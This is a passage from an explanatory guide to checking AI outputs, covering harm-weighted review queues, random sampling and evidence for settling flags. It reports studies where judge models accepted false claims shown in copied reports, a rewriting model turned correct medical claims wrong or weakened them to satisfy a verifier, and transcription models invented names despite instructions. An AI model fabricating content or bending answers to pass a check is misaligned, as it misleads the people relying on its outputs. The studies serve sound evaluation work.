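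The survey weight also loses its meaning. A firm in a sample represents other firms, but an AI output normally represents only itself. The company should instead consider who will use the output and what would happen to them if it were wrong. Influence then becomes expected harm:

score = (probability of an error) × (harm if nobody catches it)

If an output could be wrong in several ways, the company can calculate this for each type of error and add the results.

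The amount at stake is a poor measure of harm when some errors are easier to undo than others. Suppose invoice B comes from a regular supplier who would refund 95 percent of an overpayment. The expected loss from an error is then €450 instead of €9,000, and the score falls from 2,070 to about 104. If the doubt about invoice C concerns the bank account, and money sent to the wrong account would be lost, C's score stays at 150 and it now comes first.

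Harm also depends on who bears it. An underpayment of €400 may go unnoticed at a large construction firm but leave a window cleaner unable to pay the rent. If the score is based only on the amount in euros, the company will rarely review small suppliers' invoices, and errors in them will remain. The company can reduce this by measuring an error relative to what it usually pays that supplier, or by reserving some reviews for small suppliers.

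The score must also reflect what the system does when nobody reviews a flag. The formulas above assume that it keeps the raw value, so harm occurs if that value is wrong. If the validator blocks or deletes flagged values, harm occurs if the value is right. Suppose an AI system copies laboratory results into patients' records and reports a dangerously high potassium level. The validator estimates a 90 percent chance of a misreading and deletes the result. The relevant probability is now the 10 percent chance that the result is real and that a doctor will not see it. The score should be

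score = (probability that the value is true) × (harm of losing it)

A check that ranks deleted values by their probability of error would put the most likely rare truths at the bottom of the queue.

### A floor for severe cases

Expected harm can give severe but unlikely errors too low a priority. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to copy drug doses, and one flagged dose has a 0.1 percent chance of being ten times too high. If the hospital values the harm of an overdose at €50,000, the score is 50, and invoice C would come before the dose. Many people would reject that order. The score is also unreliable, because the hospital would need a very large test to tell whether the chance is 0.1 or 1 percent, and putting a price on serious injury is partly a moral judgement.

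A company can set a floor for review that doesn't rely on these numbers. It lists the outputs where an error could cause serious or irreversible harm, and a person reviews every flag on them, whatever the score. Depending on the system, the list might include drug doses, changes to a supplier's bank account or the deletion of records.

Garcia and colleagues describe something similar in US trade statistics. Most goods could be ranked by the size of their possible effect on totals, but diamonds needed close review regardless of their value, because a law aimed to stop the trade in diamonds that finance violent conflict. The Bureau also required people to review every record that its software could not correct, so the scores determined only the order of review.

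The list has to be short. If it covers half of all flags, reviewers will have to rush and the severe cases will get less attention. If even a short list produces more flags than people can review carefully, the company should hire more reviewers or stop using the system for those tasks.

### A random sample of low scores

Any score will be wrong about some outputs. Suppose an AI system counts a €2 delivery charge twice on every invoice from one group of suppliers. Even if the validator were certain of the error, each invoice would score only 2 and fall below the threshold. Over 10,000 invoices, the company would lose €20,000.

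Survey offices can catch some errors of this kind through macro-editing, which means checking totals first and looking at individual records only when a total seems wrong. Granquist (1991) reviewed studies in which this saved 35 to 80 percent of the manual work. In the example, that group of suppliers' total delivery charges would be double the correct amount. But the method works only if the company calculates a total in which the error stands out.

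A random sample can be drawn without guessing where the errors are. Ilves and Laitila propose that an office first review the records with the highest scores, then a random selection of the rest. The office can use the errors found in the random selection to work out how much bias remains after the first step, and subtract that bias from its estimate.

They tested this on simulated data in which about 40 percent of the values could be wrong. Reviewing only the highest scores left a small bias, which grew when the scores were less closely related to the value of interest. Adding the random sample removed the bias, but for the same number of reviews, the estimates were usually further from the truth because a small sample adds chance variation. So the random sample is more useful for discovering what the scores miss than for making each total more accurate.

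For AI outputs, discovering a problem can be worth far more than correcting the one output in the sample. A person who finds one double delivery charge can search for the same mistake on other invoices and have someone fix the system. Granquist's newer approach to editing also aims to use errors to find their causes. Random selection also supplies training examples that a machine-learned score would otherwise lack, and it is hard to evade. Someone who sends forged invoices can keep each amount below a threshold but cannot know which invoices the company will select at random.

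A company that can review 100 of its 1,000 daily flags might divide the work like this:

| Type of flag | Flags per day | Reviewed per day |
|---|---|---|
| On the list of severe cases | 30 | 30 |
| Highest expected harm among the rest | 60 | 60 |
| All others | 910 | 10, chosen at random |

Ten random reviews a day are too few to catch most individual errors, but they add up to 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. The company should record each output's chance of being selected, because it will need those chances to estimate how many errors it missed. It should also sample outputs that raised no flag, since a score that covers only flagged values gives no information about the rest.

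## Settling a flag: confirm, correct or leave open

A flag gives a reviewer a reason to look at a value, but not an answer. To settle it, the reviewer needs evidence other than the rule that raised it. The work has three steps:

1. Return to the source: compare the value with the document, person or instrument it came from.
2. Seek independent evidence: look for something that would show the true value even if the source were wrong.
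3. Record the outcome: mark the value as confirmed, corrected or unresolved, and keep the raw value and the reason.

Rereading an invoice shows whether the AI system misread it, but not whether the supplier made a mistake. Census offices have the same problem. The guide to CSPro, a program for processing census data, notes that the answers on the original questionnaires are often wrong or inconsistent.

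The reviewer also needs an "unresolved" option. Without it, a reviewer who finds no evidence has to either approve a doubtful value or replace it with a guess. The table shows how a company might record three flagged totals.

| Raw value | Why the validator flagged it | Status | Value to use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €19,200 | 40 times the usual amount | Confirmed | €19,200 | Purchase order for 2,000 cartons |
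| €840 | Net plus tax is €480 | Corrected | €480 | The page shows €480 |
| €6,300 | 9 times the usual amount | Unresolved | None yet, payment on hold | The page shows €6,300, but nobody can find the order |

The raw value needs its own field, so that the company can undo a correction that turns out to be wrong. The evidence should be specific enough for someone else to check a year later, such as "the page shows €480" rather than "looked too high".

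While a value is unresolved, someone still has to decide what to do with it. The company can hold a payment for a few days, but a hospital should not hold back a dangerously high potassium result. The hospital can show the result to a doctor, marked as unconfirmed, and repeat the blood test. In a report on monthly spending, the company can give the total with and without the unresolved €6,300.

### Asking people to confirm their answers

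The American Community Survey's request to confirm sex and relationship is a good model because it asks people about a conflict before anyone changes their answers. Kreider, Bates and Mayol-García (2017), in *Improving Measurement of Same-Sex Couple Households in Census Bureau Surveys*, describe a large national test of it in 2015. Suppose someone reported online that Mary was John's opposite-sex spouse but marked both as female. The next screen read "Mary is John's opposite-sex husband/wife/spouse. Is that correct?" If the person answered no, the relationship question appeared again. If they answered yes, the form asked "John is recorded as female. Is that correct?" and then the same question about Mary. People could change any answer, or skip the questions and leave the conflict in place.

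According to Walker and colleagues, the version the survey adopted in 2019 asks about the spouse's sex first, then the householder's sex, and finally the relationship. In both versions, each question repeats a recorded answer without suggesting a different one.

Of 780 married couples in the 2015 results, 46 percent said that the spouse's sex was wrong, so a program that always changed it would have been wrong about most of the others. But asking doesn't settle every flag. Another 25 percent said that everything was correct even though their answers contradicted each other, which the researchers found "a bit mystifying".

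Among opposite-sex married couples, 0.5 percent of those who answered on paper gave conflicting answers, compared with 0.03 percent of those who answered online. Across 56.5 million such couples, those rates would produce about 280,000 and 17,000 conflicts. The prompt probably does not explain the whole difference, because the online form also inserted people's names into the questions, and people who respond online tend to be younger and more educated.

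The U.S. Census Bureau's *Technical Note on Comparing Statistics on Same-Sex Couple Households* describes an older prompt, a "popup box" that appeared whenever an interviewer recorded a same-sex spouse. It therefore questioned real same-sex couples as well as mistaken entries. Once the form had separate answers for same-sex and opposite-sex spouses, the software could compare two answers about the same fact, and same-sex couples who answer consistently no longer see a prompt. A company can do something similar by extracting the quantity and unit price as well as the total, then checking for contradictions instead of questioning every large amount.

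The prompt works less well when the person answering is in a hurry. In 2019, interviewers collected 28.5 percent of the survey's responses but recorded 48.4 percent of the couples in which someone's recorded sex conflicted with their first name. Kreider and colleagues suggest that interviewers may skip such checks to save time or avoid an awkward conversation. They also could not distinguish households that skipped all the confirmation questions from those that never received them. A company should therefore record "asked, no answer" separately from "not asked".

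If a conflict remains after the questions, the Bureau edits the data and marks its changes with internal codes. In the 2019 data, it edited the sex of about 331,000 adults and the relationship of about 226,000 to make couples' answers consistent. These counts include cases where someone's sex was missing.

For the carton invoice, the company could ask the buyer, "This invoice is for 2,000 cartons and totals €19,200. Is that correct?" That is better than "Did you mean €480?", which a busy buyer might agree to without checking. Asking the AI system that read the invoice is not a substitute, because it has only the page and can't confirm what the buyer ordered.

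### What counts as independent evidence

Evidence is independent of a value if the suspected mistake could not have affected both. For example, misreading an invoice could not have affected a purchase order that the buyer entered before the invoice arrived. Similarly, a wrongly ticked box on a census form could not have affected the Social Security records that Kreider and Lofquist used, although those records contain errors of their own. A second reading by the same model is much weaker evidence, because whatever caused the first misreading may cause it again.

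The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the value is real than if it is an error:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the value is real) / (probability of the evidence if it is an error)

In the earlier example of 350 invoices reported as enormous, 50 were real and 300 were errors, so the odds that any given one was real were 1 to 6. Suppose the company can find a matching purchase order for 95 percent of real large orders and, by coincidence, for 0.1 percent of misread totals. A match then multiplies the odds by 950, which raises the probability that the total is real from 14 to 99.4 percent.

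A photocopy of the same purchase order adds no evidence about whether the total is right. Anyone who has the order can copy it, so the copy is equally likely to exist whether the total is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same.

### Copies of one report

News reports often repeat one another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. In a sample of these matches, most of the real copies were news agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner.

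The researchers then tested whether judge models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and showed them to four models along with reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Reports shown to the judge | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
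| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Adding two reprints of a report raised Llama 3.2's acceptance of lies from 6 to 71 percent, although the reprints contained no new information. The rise for phi4 was similar. The increases for the Gemini models were too small to rule out chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report. The result does not depend on forcing the judges to choose between true and false. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for 68 percent of the lies with one report and 4 percent with three copies.

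The judges accepted true claims and lies about invented people at nearly the same rates. They had no knowledge of these people, so their verdicts depended on how many reports there were and how the reports were presented.

A note about the shared source did not reliably fix the problem. It had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, even though it accepted 64 percent of the lies when it saw a single report without a note. This was an overreaction, because three copies of a report are as much evidence as one. A judge that treats a shared source as a sign of falsehood will reject rare truths that only one person witnessed.

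Removing the copies before they reach the judge works better. Metales and colleagues did this with a detector that linked articles with similar wording. It missed every article that a language model had rewritten, so they also checked what share of the names, dates and figures in the later article were new. If fewer than 40 percent were new, the system treated the article as a copy. The judge then received one report from each group of copies.

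The researchers tested this method on real news articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57 to 9 percent for reprints and from 67 to 14 percent for rewrites. The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same wording detector to find those articles. When the rewriting model also invented details, phi4 still accepted 34 percent of the false claims. The method also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and about 10 points for Llama 3.2. It did not help when two sources agreed on a lie and wrote separate reports, and it recognised only 17 percent of the pairs in which journalists had written different articles from the same source.

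Requiring two independent sources for every claim rejects any true claim that has only one. In a simulation where 80 percent of true claims had a single source, a rule that accepted claims after two apparently separate reports accepted only 22 percent of the true claims. It also accepted more than 40 percent of the copied lies, because failing to detect one copy was enough to make a single source look like two.

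### When nobody finds a source

The same formula shows how strongly a failed search suggests an error. If the company has purchase orders for 95 percent of its real large orders, failing to find one lowers the probability that an enormous total is real from 14 to 0.8 percent. If staff often order by phone, so that only 40 percent of real large orders have a purchase order, the probability falls only to 9 percent.

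Rare facts are especially likely to lack a second source, because they are often new, local or known to only a few people. Judge models that had to choose between true and false rejected such claims even when they were correct. A reviewer who finds no second source should record where they searched and leave the value unresolved, unless a real case would almost certainly have left a record there.

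### A cardiology audit

A system that corrects flagged values without first checking whether they are wrong can introduce new errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often this happened in a system that answers medical questions.

The researchers wrote 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims, compared each claim with five passages retrieved from the guidelines, and labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable". GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims and GPT-4.1-mini checked the answer again, for up to three rounds of correction. The researchers tested four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which gave 1,920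 final answers.

In the first round of checking, the verifier refuted 606 claims. The researchers examined all of them by hand, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones they counted as real errors.

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| Correct according to the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, with nothing in the guideline against it | 50 | 8% |
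| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Depending on the search method, the verifier confirmed between 44.7 and 50.6 percent of flags as errors. Counting every flag as an error would have given about twice as many errors as the verifier found.

A second model's review helped only a little. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the 606 flags using the same passages, it agreed that 383 claims were wrong, and 234 of those (61 percent) were real errors. But it also agreed with 113 of the verifier's 235 mistakes. Two models that read the same five passages can easily misread them in the same way.

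The 606 flags included many repeats, because the same claim could appear under several search methods and runs. The next table counts each claim once and shows what the correction process did to it.

| What the claim was | Claims | Ended correct | Weakened | Made wrong by correction | Kept unchanged | Unsettled or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 59 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Verifier mistake | 75 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
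| Correct by another source | 18 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Different version | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The process repaired most real errors. But 15 of the 75 correct claims that the verifier had rejected became false when GPT-5.4 rewrote them. It had instructions to fix the problem the verifier described, even when there was none. For most of the claims that were correct according to another source, it weakened the wording until the verifier accepted them. A weaker claim may be safe, but it gives the doctor less information.

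The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier rejected. Of these, 27 had been correct all along and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35 percent.

The overall result was still good. Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7 percent, contained a genuine error that the audit could identify. Masimov and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold reduction, but that compares 284 claims with 32 answers. If claims are counted both times, the number fell from 284 to 49, or by 83 percent.

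The 1.7 percent also leaves out errors that the verifier accepted. To estimate those, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The result suggests that about 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 6.7 percent. That would be about 450 of the 14,274, far more than the 49 known errors. The five mistakes the doctor found were small but specific, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline gives 170.

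One doctor made all the medical judgements, and the study covers a single specialty, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the study shows that a system can remove most of the errors it finds and still damage correct claims. The system in the study could have avoided some of this damage by letting the rewriting model dispute a flag, or by sending claims to a person when the two models disagreed. The researchers could trace the damage only because the system had stored each claim with its verdict, the passage and the verifier's reason.

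### Corrections during transcription

Some AI systems change a value before any check runs. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can transcribe scanned pages with fewer errors than older text recognition programs. They do this partly by predicting which words are likely, so they can replace a rare word with a common one.

Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, trained two models to transcribe eighteenth-century English books exactly as printed. The vision-language model, a version of Qwen, got 0.60 percent of characters wrong, compared with 1.05 percent for a model built only for text recognition. But Qwen changed "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ". It also turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning. A historian studying when a spelling disappeared would arrive at too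 early a date, and a spelling check would rate the altered text above the original.

Instructing a model not to correct or invent text does not reliably prevent it from doing so. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, which researchers use to investigate human rights abuses. Models that accepted instructions were told to preserve the spelling, not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages. Several vision-language models still corrected misspelled words, and most of those shown one unreadable passage filled it with plausible text. Some added people to lists of names or replaced one person's name with another, often where the original was legible.

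These changes barely affect the usual error rates, because a wrong name may add only a few wrong characters to a page. But in these archives, a wrong name could place the wrong person at an interrogation.

For a company, the equivalent is a supplier called "Smyth" that becomes "Smith", or an unusual product code that becomes a familiar one. The raw value in the database is then already wrong, so the company also needs to keep the original image, and a reviewer should compare rare names and codes with it character by character. Vesalainen and colleagues think that vision-language models may still be the better choice because of their lower overall error rate, if users know about these changes and watch for them.

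### Models that revise their own answers

A simpler way to handle a flag is to tell the model to check its answer again. This adds no new evidence, so the model may correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 29 open-weight models. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong, so its score fell from 1,220 to 1,216. Many of its attempts had reached a length limit before the model finished reasoning, so the result might differ with a higher limit.

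The net effect depends on how accurate the model was at the start. If *A* is its initial accuracy, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *H* the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*

Phi-4 spoiled more answers than it repaired, because it started with 1,220 correct answers and only 99 wrong ones. It repaired 27 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.5 percent of the correct ones. To break even, it needed a repair rate about 12 times its spoiling rate, but the actual ratio was about 11.

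A weak model has more to gain from revising its answers. On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, which raised its accuracy from 17 to 43 percent but lost 19 percent of the answers it had originally got right. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. In a separate comparison of prompts on those questions, Zhang found that pressing a model harder to change its answer increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

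Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found a better balance with a method in which the model looks for its first wrong step and starts again from there. When eight models judged their own answers, they corrected 10.8 percent of the wrong ones and spoiled 3.9 percent of the correct ones. By the formula above, those rates would raise accuracy for a model that starts below about 73 percent and lower it for one that starts above, though a more accurate model may have better rates.

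The method improved results by 15 to 31 percent when an outside check had already established that an answer was wrong. The models then had no correct answers to change into wrong ones. This supports confirming that a flagged answer is wrong before asking a model to correct it. When most flagged totals are right, "Check the total again" is a risky instruction. "The total does not match the net amount and tax on the page" gives the model a specific mismatch to resolve.

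### When to correct automatically

People can't settle every flag. The CSPro guide warns that correcting a census by hand could take years and would introduce many human errors. Software can safely make a correction when only one repair is possible and the company knows how the error arose.

Misreading the German amount "1.250" as 1.25 can meet both conditions. If the company knows that this supplier always uses a point to mark thousands, the cause is clear and multiplying by 1,000 corrects the error. The software can check the result against the quantity and price before saving the correction.

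Van der Loo describes software for such cases at Statistics Netherlands, which repairs wrong signs, swapped values and rounding errors in business data and logs every correction. One function, *correctTypos*, looks for typing errors in figures that should add up. It measures how far a possible repair is from the original by counting the characters someone would have to add, remove, replace or swap.

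For example, a total of €840 is inconsistent with a net amount of €400 and tax of €80. Swapping the first two digits of the total gives €480, which makes the sum correct. Changing the net amount to €760 or the tax to €440 would also make the sum correct, but each needs two character changes, and a net amount of €760 would not match 50 cartons at €8. Only the change to €480 needs a single edit and satisfies the other rules.

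The sums cannot show whether the AI system or the supplier swapped the digits, so the software has to reread the page before correcting anything. Fellegi and Holt's principle of changing the fewest values can likewise suggest a repair without establishing what caused the error.

A repair can leave a record that breaks fewer rules than before but is still not valid, a status that R Documentation's *correctTypos* calls "partial." A company should keep such a record in the review queue, because the remaining conflict may mean that the first repair was wrong.

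Breaking a soft rule never meets the two conditions, because it does not prove there is an error. But many automatic editing programs treat soft rules as hard ones, so they will replace correct but rare facts as well as misreadings.

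## Measuring whether the check works

A validator can run for years without anyone learning what it misses, because reviewers see only what it flags. To judge it, a company needs to know three shares together:

1. Hit rate: the share of flagged values that are errors.
2. Missed errors: the share of all errors that raise no flag.
3. Flagged rare truths: the share of verified rare truths that the check wrongly flags.

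Raising the hit rate usually means missing more errors, while a validator that flagged everything would miss none but would flag every rare truth.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are errors and 50 are rare truths.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct values | 100 | 9,800 | 9,900 |
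| Rare truths among the correct values | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The validator is right about 9,880 of 10,000 outputs, an accuracy of 98.8 percent. It flags only 1 percent of the correct values but 90 percent of the rare truths. If it stopped flagging rare truths, its accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point. A validator that flagged nothing would be more accurate than this one, at 99 percent.

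Ren (2026) found the same problem when choosing a judge model in *MAM-AI*, an evaluation of a medical assistant. Physicians had marked most of the criteria for the answers as met, so a "judge" that always answered "met" agreed with them 85.2 percent of the time. The model Ren chose, gpt-oss-120b, agreed only 81.6 percent of the time, but it correctly marked 67.9 percent of the unmet criteria as unmet, while the trivial judge missed all of them.

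For the third share, the company also needs to count how many of the flagged rare truths were confirmed, replaced or deleted. Confirming a value takes a reviewer a few minutes, but if software replaces or deletes it, the company loses a true fact. In the cardiology audit, for example, automatic correction turned correct claims into false ones.

### Building the test data

To measure how often the validator flags rare but true values, the company should start from a record that doesn't depend on the validator. For example, it can take its 200 largest purchase orders, find the matching invoices and count how many the validator flagged. The list of flagged values that reviewers have confirmed as correct can't be used to calculate this rate, because the validator flagged every value on it. The list is still useful for testing whether a revised rule would no longer flag those values.

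Real errors are harder to collect. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models' natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, costly to label and different from model to model. Researchers therefore often plant errors in correct text, so they know exactly where each one is. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) also describe an intermediate kind of error, which a model makes itself under conditions that testers set up to cause mistakes. They argue that a score depends on both the detector and the test set, so a detector that scores well on planted errors may not do as well on real ones.

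Planted errors can be much too easy to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with its source. The detectors flagged none of the correct answers in a set where researchers had created the errors by swapping answers between questions, but they flagged all of the correct answers in a set with subtler errors written by ChatGPT. A swapped answer is usually off topic, whereas a model's own mistake tends to fit the topic and style of a correct answer.

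*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same idea. A model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions in documents, such as "dolphin choir", but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning the testers had reversed. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

Planted errors can still be good training material. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector only on planted errors in restored images. Its AUC was 0.91 on planted errors that conflicted with the original measurement, 0.77 on those that did not, and 0.73 on real errors. The detector had learned something that applied to real errors, but a company that tested it only on the first kind of planted error would have overestimated how well it detects real errors.

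The labels need checking too. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers. Many automatic methods treated anything missing from a short reference answer as an error, even if it was true. This is particularly harmful when testing for rare truths, because the test will credit the check for flagging a true but unusual fact that the reference leaves out. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with people improved when the judge was asked whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it.

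### Sampling outputs that raised no flag

To find out what a validator misses, people have to check a random sample of the outputs it did not flag. If a share *p* of these outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random ones contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, a formula also found in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

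*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 outputs, *p* is 0.99 percent, so if reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300, the company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. *p* is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

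The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2 percent. Even with an error rate below 1 percent, 50,000 unflagged outputs could contain nearly 500 errors.

Suppose a validator raises 1,000 flags, of which 250 are real errors, and leaves 50,000 outputs unflagged. Reviewers check 300 of the unflagged outputs and find 3 errors, or 1 percent. That suggests about 500 errors among all the unflagged outputs, so the validator has missed about two thirds of the 750 errors. The estimate is rough, because 3 errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. The validator could therefore have missed as few as 29 percent of the errors or as many as 85 percent. Even the low figure is a substantial share, and a larger sample would narrow the range.

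### Estimating the bias that remains

The same kind of sample can correct a total after selective editing, as Ilves and Laitila propose. For a company that processes all its invoices, their estimate becomes

corrected total = total after selective review − sum of (*eₖ* / *πₖ*)

Here *eₖ* is the error in sampled record *k* (the reported value minus the true value), and *πₖ* is that record's chance of selection. Suppose each unreviewed invoice has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, and the sample contains 20 invoices that are each €2 too high because of a double delivery charge. Each sampled error represents about 100 such errors, so the company subtracts 20 × €2 / 0.01, or €4,000.

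The random sample usually reduced precision when the simulated errors largely cancelled out. But when Ilves and Laitila simulated errors that all went in one direction, reviewing only the records with the highest scores left the total wrong by 18 to 32 percent. Combining that review with the random sample removed the bias, and the typical error was a third to a fifth as large for about the same number of reviews.

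This is a strong argument for the random sample in AI systems, where one fault can push many outputs in the same direction. A company can't know beforehand whether its unreviewed errors cancel out, but the sample will help it find out.

### Predicting the effect of a looser rule

Before relaxing a rule, a company can use old data to predict what it would miss. Silva and colleagues describe a tool for this, SNOWDON-X, developed by the UK's Office for National Statistics and the University of Southampton. It needs the raw values from a past survey, the values after review, and both versions of the rules. It then works in four steps:

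1. Apply the current rules to the raw values and count the flagged records.
2. Apply the looser rules to the same values and count again.
3. Subtract to find how many reviews the office would save.
4. Check which of the skipped records reviewers had changed, and calculate how much those missed corrections would have affected each total.

The last step includes every correction to a record, even to values that are not part of the relaxed rule. Suppose a firm reports a turnover of 120 and total costs of 150, including employment costs of 140. A rule that turnover must exceed total costs flags the record, and a reviewer lowers total costs to 110 and employment costs to 100. If the office relaxes the rule to allow total costs of up to twice the turnover, it will miss both errors, even though employment costs are not part of the rule.

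The office used the tool on 22,704 short questionnaires from a business survey. By changing 16 rules, the office could avoid reviewing 617 of the 10,211 flagged records, or 6 percent. The largest predicted bias in any total was 0.65 percent, in the catering sector. The looser rules there would have missed 136 errors, but those errors were too small to change the totals much.

The tool treats the reviewed data as free of errors, which Silva and colleagues call a strong assumption. If a reviewer wrongly changed a rare but correct value, the tool counts flagging it as a success and not flagging it as a missed error. Its results will therefore tend to support keeping rules that lead reviewers to change correct values. It also can't predict the effect of a stricter rule, because nobody reviewed the additional records such a rule would flag.

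### Detectors for errors in peer reviews

Reviews of papers submitted to scientific conferences can contain false claims about the papers. For example, one reviewer asked why a paper used a threshold of 0.5, but the paper gave 0.2. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could detect such errors. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers, without using any detector's output, and found 20 errors.

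The table gives each model's true-positive rate (the share of errors caught) and false-positive rate (the share of correct reviews wrongly flagged). The hit rates are calculated from the counts. Models labelled "trained" were trained on reviews with planted errors.

| Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.3% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 33.0% | 5% |
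| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 29.5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 34.0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 100% | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 80% | 23.1% | 6% |

The trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20 errors but also flagged 252 correct reviews. Its overall accuracy was 78 percent, while a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 98 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors but raised only three false alarms. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in errors caught is weak evidence, because a detector that missed 14 percent of errors would still catch all 20 about 5 percent of the time.

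The trained Qwen3-32B had looked much better on planted errors, with a hit rate of 87 percent. But about half the reviews in that test contained an error, compared with 1.7 percent of the real reviews. Even if its false-positive rate had stayed at about 13 percent, as in the planted test, its hit rate on the real reviews would have been only about 12 percent. A company should therefore recalculate a published hit rate for its own base rate before relying on it.

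Because the trained detector narrowed 1,161 reviews to 272, Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first stage and having a person or a stronger model make the final decision. In a separate run on 13,803 reviews, people inspected 200 of the detector's flags and confirmed 11. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper to criticise it, and the detector flagged the claim without identifying it as the paper's.

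### A medical detector and its second pass

Ren's assistant answers questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. To test whether models kept to the medical guidelines, Ren gave them the relevant passages for 2,989 questions and used a detector called Lynx to flag answers that contradicted or went beyond those passages. Lynx's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was only 0.36 to 0.57, depending on the model and prompt. It often flagged responses that were merely incomplete or declined to answer.

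Ren therefore added a second pass in which GPT-5 reread every flagged answer and sorted it by cause. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as real errors. The table compares two prompts for the model the assistant uses and leaves out a few unclear cases.

| Result of the second pass | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 51 | 44 |
| Unsupported additions | 28 | 55 |
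| Omissions | 63 | 26 |
| Refusals | 27 | 7 |
| All flags | 169 | 132 |
| Real errors | 79 | 99 |

The new prompt asked the model to give concrete advice instead of sending people to a doctor. The number of flags fell by 22 percent, but the number of real errors rose by 25 percent. Without the second pass, Ren could have concluded that the new prompt made the answers more faithful to the guidelines. (By these counts, 75 percent of the flags under the new prompt were real errors, which is above the reported range for precision, so that range is best treated as approximate.)

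A second pass over flagged answers cannot find errors the first pass missed. To estimate those, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 unflagged answers for each combination of model and prompt. This raised the estimated error rate for the new prompt from 3.3 to 23.1 percent, and for one version of a much larger model from 1 percent, the lowest in the study, to 96 percent, the highest. Ren attributes the second increase to the larger model's longer answers, because GPT-5 counted sound advice as an error if it was not in the three passages provided.

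Ren is right not to trust the higher figures, but the lower ones include only errors that Lynx flagged. A sample of 50 would have been too small even if every judgement had been correct. If it had contained no errors, the true rate could still have been nearly 6 percent, or more than 160 missed errors among about 2,800 unflagged answers. Clinicians could check this better by judging a larger random sample and separating unsupported statements from false ones.

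### Clusters of flags

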